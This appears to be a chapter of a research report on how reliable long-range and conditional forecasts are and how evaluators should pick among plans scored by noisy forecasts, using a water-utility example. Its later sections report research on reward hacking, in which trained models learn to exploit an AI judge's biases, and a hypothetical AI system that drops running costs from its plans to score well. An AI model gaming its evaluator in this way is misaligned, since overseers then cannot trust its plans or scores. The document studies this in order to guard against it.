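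Without stated probabilities, a forecaster who was right 50% of the time could have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since the organisers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the results. Because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, an auditor who finds that one group did better cannot tell which of its habits helped. Muehlhauser also argued that a grant-maker's questions differ from those in any collection of past forecasts. He concluded that Open Philanthropy should record its own forecasts and wait to see how they turn out.

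Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, judges a similar record more favourably in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored hundreds of them for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky considered only those made at least 30 years ahead. The blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached the opposite conclusion. Luu also graded a few people he remembered as having good records. The table gives some of the results.

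| Forecaster | Who chose the forecaster | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Karnofsky | about half |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Karnofsky | about half |
| Robert Heinlein | Karnofsky | about 35% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Luu, from Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu, from Wikipedia's list | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu, from Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu, from memory | 50% |
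| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu, from memory | 100% |

Karnofsky acknowledges that he had no baseline for Asimov's or Heinlein's predictions, and asks readers to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. He found Asimov's correct predictions detailed and far from obvious, while some of Heinlein's, such as that there would be no time travel, were trivial. Caplan's perfect score is hard to interpret for the same reason, because he earned it mostly by betting on very conservative outcomes against people who had made rash predictions.

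The grading is uncertain too. Kurzweil's supporters claim that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu scored a list cited by one of those supporters at 7%. Luu attributes the failures to Kurzweil assuming accelerating growth nearly everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year annually. The actual increase was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

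Karnofsky argues that novelists' casual guesses did tolerably well, so careful forecasts should do better, and that even a mediocre record is good enough to take a possible future seriously. That may be right for choosing which scenarios to study, but an evaluator scoring a particular plan needs more, since a forecaster who is right half the time may be no more accurate than the base rate. Luu's account of forecasters' methods is more useful here. Those with poor records applied one favourite idea to every subject and rarely examined their mistakes, while those with better records knew their subject in depth. Luu acknowledges that he picked the successful group from memory, so the comparison is only suggestive.

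### Forecasts about AI

Some plans depend on what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, and forecasts of that now have a track record. In 2023, after critics called its forecasts near chance, Metaculus reviewed 152 resolved questions about AI. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and its weighted Metaculus Prediction had 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The other 88 questions asked for a number, and Metaculus scored them by averaging the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the answer be below x?" On these, the community prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range.

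That is a skill of 17% to 27% on the yes-or-no questions and 40% to 44% on the others, but only against weak rules. Metaculus did not compare its forecasts with the base rate of Yes answers or with a continuing trend. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on such questions, so the community prediction's score was consistent with good calibration.

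In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on 69 resolved questions with horizons from six months to several years. He found no sign that accuracy fell between questions under a year and those of about two years, but he had few questions and a noisy measure. About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly across the possible outcomes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

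*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters were too pessimistic. The machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not.

Forecasts in a survey for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. OpenAI's o3 raised some of the best scores just as the survey began, and the table gives those scores in brackets.

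| Measure | Starting value (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
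| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On nearly every row, the median forecast was far closer to the outcome than "no change" would have been. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasters missed by 7 points and assuming no change from o3's score would have missed by 9. The revenue forecast was poor partly because the starting figure was several months old. Tripling an up-to-date figure of about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters expected, would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of actual revenue. Some forecasters also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.8, roughly the highest average the tasks allow, although they could have looked up that limit.

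Expert panels have done worse than this self-selected group. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a late 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a set of only 15 hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, or 33%, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader of the post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

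The panel again fell behind AI progress in the spring, on a less fragile measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

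For AI benchmarks, the simplest sensible rule is therefore to start from the latest score and assume recent growth will continue. An evaluator can check within months whether her own forecasts beat that rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends this kind of practice, through frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated on an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

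### The water utility's two horizons

For the leak-repair programme, the managers could ask whether the flow gauges will show losses at least 20% lower six months after work starts. The town's own repair records, or a neighbour's, would show how far off engineers' past estimates of the water saved were. The baseline forecast is that losses stay the same. New leaks will appear and a hard frost could burst some pipes, but most pipes wear out slowly and six months is short. If the engineers' past estimates were clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change, the managers can trust this forecast for the full six months.

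The pricing reform depends on several forecasts, and some can be made further ahead than others. The number of residents in eight years is the most predictable. Past population forecasts for countries imply an average error of about 6% at eight years. At 20 years, errors for countries with under a million people were roughly 1.6 times the average, so 10% is a reasonable guess for a town. A new housing estate could make the error larger, though the utility can count its current customers exactly. It is harder to forecast how much each household will cut its use once it pays by volume. The best evidence would be other utilities' forecasts from before they installed meters, compared with what then happened. Suppose those forecasts missed total demand by 8%.

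Nobody can forecast the rainfall of one summer eight years away, so the managers should use the historical average. If rain moves a single year's demand by 8%, and the three errors are independent, the forecast error for demand in the eighth year is √(10² + 8² + 8²), or about 15%. Forecasting average demand over all eight years instead would cut the error due to rain to about 8/√8, or 3%, and the total error to 13%, even if the other errors stayed the same. Better rainfall models would therefore help little, and the managers would gain more from studying household responses and building plans.

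The reform also depends on future councils keeping the charge. Muehlhauser's example of a question that forecasters probably cannot answer better than chance is which party will hold the majority two elections from now. If the town votes every four years, and each election has a 20% chance of bringing in a council that abolishes the charge, the reform has a 64% chance of lasting eight years. The managers should base the 20% on how often other towns have abolished such charges, not on their impression of local politics.

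## Predicting what a plan would change

To decide whether to install meters, the town's managers need more than an accurate forecast of water demand in eight years; they need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the town carries out a particular plan. The plan's predicted effect is the difference between the forecast with the plan and the forecast without it. The economist David Bernard calls a forecast of how the world will look a "state" forecast, and a forecast of the difference an action makes an "impact" forecast. He uses these terms in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, an appeal on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects. He later wrote there that almost all earlier research was on state forecasts.

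A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose towns usually install water meters when their reservoirs are running low. Someone who studies past cases will rightly expect more shortages in towns with new meters than in towns without them, even though the meters make shortages rarer. A town's managers should compare what would happen there with and without meters, given its current reservoir levels.

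### Errors that cancel

Each plan's outcome is the plan's own effect plus a background, which includes everything that would happen anyway. Subtracting one plan's outcome from the other's removes the background, so the managers can be wrong about the background and still compare the plans correctly.

Their forecast of demand in the eighth year had an error of about 15%, combining errors of 10% from the number of residents, 8% from how households respond to the charge and 8% from rainfall. Suppose they expect demand of 100 units without the reform and 88 with it. If the town has 10% more residents than forecast, demand will be 110 without the reform and 96.8 with it. Both forecasts are about 10 units too low, but the saving is 13.2 units instead of 12, an error of 1.2. The error from rainfall shrinks in the same way, to about 1 unit. The 8-unit error from household response doesn't shrink,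 because only the reform triggers that response.

The error in the predicted saving is therefore √(8² + 1.2² + 1²), or about 8 units. If errors follow a bell curve, there is a 93% chance that the reform will cut demand, even though the managers can't predict demand itself to within 15%.

How much of the error cancels depends on how much of it the two forecasts share. If each has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ at 10, that is 4.5 for a correlation of 0.9, 10 for 0.5 and 14 for 0. The difference between two plans' outcomes is therefore easier to forecast than either outcome only if the correlation is above 0.5. A correlation that high is likely for two plans in the same town over the same years, but less likely for a reform in one country and a research project in another.

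### Small differences and a single town

However, the managers are choosing between the reform and the leak-repair programme, not between the reform and doing nothing. Suppose the leak-repair programme would save 8 units, with a typical error of 3. The reform is then expected to save 4 units more, with an error of about 9 on that difference, so the chance that it saves more is only 68%. The difference between two leading plans will often be smaller than the difference between either plan and doing nothing.

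Differences this small are also hard to confirm afterwards. Suppose outcomes vary between towns with a standard deviation of 10, and one plan is better by 1 on average. If one town tries each plan, the better plan comes out ahead only 53% of the time. Researchers usually want a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of towns they need for each plan is

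n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 1² ≈ 1,570,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two requirements. If the better plan led by only 0.5, they would need four times as many. Shared background helps here too. If researchers could pair towns so similar that their outcomes had a correlation of 0.9, and gave each plan to one town in every pair, about 157 pairs would be enough.

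The town will carry out only one plan, so nobody will score the managers' forecast for the plan they rejected. Tetlock and colleagues could rescore their 25-year forecasts against other possible histories only by inventing those histories. An evaluator can therefore judge plans for decades and get little feedback on whether she picks the better one.

Results from other towns can fill some of the gap, but a plan's effects also depend on local circumstances. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) measured how well past trials of development programmes predict new ones. For 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash grants and school enrolment, she left out each study in turn and predicted its result from the others. The predictions missed by an average of 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome, which is larger than the difference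 of 0.1 standard deviations between the plans in the calculation above.

*Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) explains that statisticians have methods for transferring a trial's result to another population in the same period, but that forecasting the effect of a future action is harder because the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect change over time. A neighbouring town's trial of water charges would show how households responded at the incomes and prices of the time, and the managers would have to forecast both for the next eight years.

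### Predicting the results of trials

Randomised trials make it possible to score forecasts of a programme's effect. Researchers choose at random who takes part, and the outcomes of the people left out show roughly what would have happened without the programme. Forecasters can then compare their earlier predictions with the measured effect.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions about studies before seeing the results, has run many such comparisons. In one project, people predicted how well various measures would encourage households in Andalusia to save water, which is close to what the utility's managers need to know. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average,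 but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

The platform recommends averaging even a small group's forecasts, pulling the result towards realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to people with good records. Most evaluators of AI plans have no such benchmark, but they can assume their first estimate of a plan's benefit is probably too high.

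Language models now make the same kind of forecast. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer survey questions as representative samples of Americans would. They predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments by comparing the simulated answers of people who had seen different messages. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports that the model overestimated the size of effects. The model's correlations were lower in 15 "megastudies", large studies that each test many treatments, but were comparable to those of pooled experts.

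*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model forecasts of the results of a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

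Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still contain mistakes that matter to an evaluator. Someone who predicts twice the true size of every effect has a correlation of 1 and would rank equally expensive plans correctly, but would sometimes approve a plan that costs more than it is worth. Averaging also removes much of the error in individual forecasts, so the correlation for 119 experts combined is a poor guide to how accurate one expert is alone. And survey experiments usually measure their effects within minutes, on people answering questions, whereas a water charge has to change what households do for years.

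Models predict an effect less accurately when it depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Accuracy also varied for field experiments, which test programmes in ordinary life. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time across several hundred of them, but was less accurate for studies about gender or outside the West.

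Vivalt's 2026 paper is the most demanding test so far, because it requires forecasts of the size of effects in economics trials rather than their order. She had AI models write questions from plans that researchers had registered before running their studies. She then asked six models for forecasts without web access. One of the six, GPT-6 Astra, had also reviewed the questions. To keep the models from recalling the answers, she used only results first published after each model's training data ended. The table shows the mean squared error on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, in squared standard deviations of the outcome.

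| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's skill is 47% against predicting no effect and 39% against the average of the other papers. It beat both rules by more on the questions where Vivalt could remove the trials' own sampling error. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

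However, Astra's absolute error averaged 0.098 standard deviations, almost as large as the difference between the two plans in the calculation above. Some of that error would cancel when comparing two plans, but Vivalt did not test pairs of competing plans. She also did not compare the models with people or split the errors by horizon.

The sample was selective too. The models wrote 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 passed the matching and quality checks, mostly because the papers did not report a result that fitted the question. Researchers who publish detailed plans may also run the studies that are easiest to forecast. In Vivalt's data, longer study descriptions tended to go with smaller errors. This may not hold when an AI system describes its own plan, since it might choose details that please the evaluator.

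### Effects that take years to appear

Very few studies have tested impact forecasts at long horizons. Bernard's project comes closest to the managers' problem. He wanted to learn how accuracy falls with the horizon and when experienced forecasters do better than academics in the subject. The resulting study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had tracked a programme's effects for at least five years. Academics and experienced forecasters both beat members of the public. The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure of accuracy, partly because they were better calibrated.

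But neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants extra information about good forecasting practice, the programme or the local setting, and found no evidence that it helped. Bernard recruited fewer experienced forecasters than he had hoped, because many would not work for $50 an hour. A more serious limit is that all 25,980 forecasts concern just seven programmes, too few to show how accuracy falls with the horizon for programmes in general.

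*Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports on a randomised programme of community-driven development, a decentralised form of aid, in Sierra Leone 11 years after it began. The researchers found large, lasting gains in local public goods and market activity, and modest gains in local institutions. They also collected forecasts from policy and academic experts in Sierra Leone and abroad. The local policymakers, who presumably knew the setting best, were too optimistic.

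Experts also forecast the results of a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme. Chris Blattman, one of its researchers, says on the Social Science Prediction Platform's site that neither the forecasts nor the results were what his team expected.

This is limited evidence for an evaluator who has to reward a plan with effects eight years away, and it gives her no reason to think that people can forecast far-off effects better than simple rules can. Trials with long follow-ups are also probably not typical, since researchers have more reason to return to a programme that worked at first.

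### Forecasts attached to grants

Open Philanthropy's staff have the longest public record of forecasts tied to their own decisions. When they recommend a grant, they can add predictions about what will follow, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. They had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The table shows how often the predicted events happened.

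| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good overall, but the predictions above 90% were overconfident. There were only eight of these, but a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get three or more out of eight wrong less than 1% of the time. The middle rows matter more because they cover 324 predictions. Events that staff called 55% likely happened almost as often as events they called 75% likely, so a plan rated at 75% was hardly more likely to succeed than one rated at 55%.

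Open Phil's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of their predictions came true, so forecasting that base rate every time would have scored about 0.25, which puts the staff's skill at 13%. Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split the score into a calibration error of 0.004, a resolution of 0.037 and an uncertainty of 0.250. The calibration error is much smaller than that of Tetlock's specialists, but resolution was 15% of the uncertainty, about the same share as for the specialists. Muehlhauser guessed that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that resolution takes research into each question. The staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

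Prieto found no clear relation between accuracy and horizon. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and about half looked no more than two years. He suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless, which would have left the long-range and short-range questions about equally hard. He also suggests that some outcomes depend on the number of steps in a process rather than on time. For example, a research project's findings may be no harder to predict if the project finishes a year late.

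Staff usually scored their own predictions because they were also the ones in touch with the grantees. They could choose easy questions or settle unclear cases in their own favour without meaning to. Some predictions were about their own later decisions, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew the grant. In the slides, Prieto says he is "very scared" that staff would game the measure once it mattered. Outsiders could do the scoring, but they would need confidential information and detailed knowledge of each grant, and their questions might annoy the grantees.

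Even perfect scoring would not show what the grants changed. A grantee who opens two European offices might have opened them anyway, and the staff forecast only what will happen after the grant. The utility's managers could avoid this problem by writing down forecasts of water use under both the reform and the repair programme before they choose. Someone outside the utility could then read the meters and score the forecast for the plan the managers carry out. The other forecast would stay unscored, but the difference between the two would record the saving the managers expect, which they could compare with the results of towns that made the opposite choice.

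## Choosing among plans when forecasts are noisy

The utility's managers have a forecast for each plan, and the obvious choice is the plan with the highest forecast. An AI system can write a hundred plans almost as easily as two, so the managers could also choose from a longer list. This usually gets them a better plan, but it makes the winning forecast less trustworthy. Every forecast combines a plan's merit with the forecaster's error, and the top plan in a long list probably ranks first partly because the error was in its favour.

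### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than they expected.

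The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen is then often the one that is actually best. A mistake in the 2006 simulation made the disappointment look smaller than it is, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. The table shows the average disappointment for each gap between neighbouring true values, both in units of the typical error.

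| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment, 2006 figure | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, people pick the best option nearly three times in four but still overestimate its value by about half a typical error, so the highest forecast can be much too high even when the choice is right.

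This may explain some of the cost overruns on roads and railways. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that such projects on average cost more and deliver less than forecast. They blamed deliberate misrepresentation, arguing that honest errors would average about zero. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) do not deny that some promoters lie, but they argue that honest errors average about zero across all proposed projects. Governments mostly build the ones with favourable forecasts. They prove that this selection alone produces overruns, and that a stricter approval standard makes the average error larger.

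### The best-looking of a hundred plans

A simple model shows how large the effect can get. Let V be a plan's true value and F = V + e its forecast, where e is the error. V and e are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for V and s for e.

Forecasts therefore have a variance of 1 + s². Their correlation with the true values is r = 1/√(1 + s²), so their standard deviation is 1/r. Reliability is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences between plans, which is 1/(1 + s²), or r². A plan with forecast F has an expected true value of r²F, because on average only a fraction r² of a high forecast is merit and the rest is error.

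On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The plan with the highest forecast out of 100 therefore has an average forecast of 2.51/r, and multiplying by r² gives its expected true value, 2.51r.

| Correlation r | Reliability r² | Expected forecast of the best-looking plan | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
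| 0.3 | 0.09 | 8.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.1 | 0.25 |

When r is 0.1, the managers would expect a plan 25 standard deviations better than average and get one that beats about 60% of the others. A longer list of plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's forecast and its true value. With r at 0.3, asking for 1,000 plans instead of 100 raises the expected true value from 0.75 to 0.97 standard deviations above average, but raises the expected forecast from 8.4 to 10.8.

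A perfect forecaster would get a plan worth 2.51, and a random pick would be worth 0 on average, so in this model r is the share of the possible gain that a noisy forecaster captures. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured that share for an AI judge. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg checked its top-ranked answers against reference scores. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its top-ranked answers captured 21% of the possible gain, a little less than the 27% that this model predicts from the same-prompt correlation.

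The two correlations differ because some prompts get good answers from everyone and others get poor ones. A judge who can recognize which prompts are which will look accurate overall, even if they can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that water reforms do better in rich towns may have an excellent record across many towns and still be unable to rank five reforms for one town. The managers should therefore measure r among plans like those they are choosing between.

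Landesberg also found that the judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When he asked it directly which of two answers was better, the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Asking for direct comparisons did not always help when the judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget.

### Shrinking each forecast

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known about such options beforehand. In the model above, that means multiplying each forecast by its reliability. A forecast of 8.37 with a reliability of 0.09 becomes 0.75, which is what the managers should expect.

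If all the plans have the same horizon and reliability, this changes every forecast in the same proportion and keeps the ranking the same. The managers would pick the same plan, although they might decide it is no longer worth its cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau make a similar point about governments that add a standard percentage to every project's cost forecast. Their budgets become more realistic, but they keep choosing the same projects unless they know that some classes of project overrun more than others.

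When plans have different horizons, adjusting for reliability can reverse their ranking. Suppose the managers forecast a value of +2 for a repair plan and +5 for a pricing reform, measured in standard deviations of plans' true values. The six-month repair forecast has a reliability of 0.8, so the plan's expected value is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The eight-year reform forecast has a reliability of 0.2, so the plan's expected value is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The managers should choose the repairs.

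Choosing plans by their raw forecasts would systematically favour distant ones. Reliabilities of 0.8 for repair plans and 0.2 for reforms correspond to typical errors of 0.5 and 2. Suppose the AI system writes 50 repair plans and 50 reforms, equally good on average. The best-looking repair plan would on average have a forecast of 2.5 and a true value of 2.0, while the best-looking reform would have a forecast of 5.0 and a true value of 1.0. Managers who compared raw forecasts would nearly always choose a reform and get, on average, half the value of the best-looking repair plan. If they also trained the system on those forecasts, it would learn to propose plans with distant effects, because those plans get the highest forecasts.

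The correction is accurate only if the estimate of reliability is, and reliability depends on how much true values vary as well as on the size of the errors. If reforms' true values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with the same typical error of 2, the reliability would be 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the reform would be worth 2.5. The correction also depends on the average value of plans of the same kind, which the calculations above take to be zero, because it moves each forecast towards that average. If past reforms were worth +1 on average, this one would be worth 1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8. With either change, the reform would rank first again.

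So the managers need a record of similar plans more than they need a better formula. With an average of zero, the reform beats the repairs whenever its reliability is above 1.6/5 = 0.32, so they only have to decide whether eight-year forecasts are more reliable than that.

David Bernard's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates how quickly reliability falls for one kind of forecast. Bernard used a statistical method to predict the results of development trials 1 to 20 years ahead, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. The errors grew gradually and roughly linearly with the horizon. If programmes' effects average zero and vary equally at every horizon, as he assumes, longer-range forecasts should count for less. His data suggest that reliability declines slowly over twenty years, but his extrapolation to centuries is very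 sensitive to his modelling choices. If effects vary more at long horizons, reliability could hold steady even as errors grow.

Companies that run thousands of experiments are better placed to estimate reliability. Meta tests product changes on randomly chosen users and launches the ones that look best, so its estimates for launched changes tend to be too high. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) shrink each estimate by a factor fitted to that experiment instead of using one factor for all. They report smaller bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own tests. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the objective, such as estimating the selected option's value or limiting regret over the choice. A manager setting next year's budget may therefore want to adjust the same forecasts differently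 from a manager choosing a plan.

### When a plan's author can influence the errors

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster's errors don't depend on who wrote the plan. That assumption can fail in public works. An article in ENR, a construction industry magazine, quotes a traffic forecaster who describes ministers pressing their advisers, and the advisers pressing consultants, until "the forecasts get 'talked up'". A promoter who can do this gets more projects approved, and shrinking every forecast by the same factor will not remove the advantage.

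Training can lead an AI system to exploit an evaluator's errors without the system intending to. Suppose the evaluator tends to overlook running costs when a plan leaves them out, and one in a hundred of the system's early plans omits them. Those plans score well, so after enough rounds of training most plans omit their running costs. The evaluator's reliability was measured on the early plans, so that estimate is now far too high. Multiplying scores by it would shrink the plans' real merit and the exploited error by the same proportion.

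Revising a plan to raise its score can lower its true quality only if the evaluator's error depends on something the plan's author can change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts all its scores by the same amount, which cannot make true quality fall while the scores rise. An evaluator who overrates every plan by 10% will be disappointed by the results but will still rank the plans correctly.

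*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Nobody can normally observe these parts separately, so the researchers built a judge with a known flaw. One AI judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained a small language model on the combined score, using four such features on each of two task sets, one medical and one about following instructions.

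In six of the eight combinations, the combined score kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. The model began exploiting the flaw between steps 68 and 478 of training, and sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two combinations it never learned to exploit the flaw, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by accident. The flaws were artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a flaw during training without anyone pointing it out.

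AI judges make mistakes even when they don't have to forecast. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge gave credit for each checklist item it judged an answer to satisfy, and three stronger AI models marked the same answers without influencing training. When the judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini), the share of newly credited items that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

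Many of the weak judge's wrong credits were mistakes that an evaluator of plans could easily make. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, assumed that the answer had said something it had not, or accepted a sentence on roughly the right topic. The strong judge made the same mistakes in about the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The weak judge's scores did not show the decline.

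Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found the same pattern in 2023. They used a large AI model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the true score, and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against the imitations, the true score rose and then fell. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much later the peak comes with more feedback. They trained imitations on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each to pick the best answer from up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest true score each imitation could reach.

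That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much feedback would raise it by only about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both curves rise very slowly. The theory from Aouad and colleagues treats the task as choosing among independent values that follow a bell curve, much like the hundred-plan model. It implies that designers should increase how hard a system optimizes only in step with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this on human preferences.

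Another defence is to have the judge write its own answer before it reads the system's, so that a persuasive answer cannot sway it. According to *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), this helps only to the extent that the judge can do the task itself. On a task the judge could not solve, answering first made results worse in both runs, and in one of them the system ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's own answers. Similarly, writing her own eight-year forecast before reading the plan would protect an evaluator from the plan's rhetoric but not from errors in her forecast.

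### Does noisy selection still beat a random choice?

When forecast errors are independent of the plans, a poor forecast is still better than none, so the managers may as well choose the plan with the highest one. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that if better projects get better forecasts, apart from independent errors, projects selected by forecast are better on average than projects picked at random. In their simulations based on 461 Swedish transport proposals, choosing the 100 with the highest ratio of forecast benefits to costs did far better than choosing at random, even with large errors.

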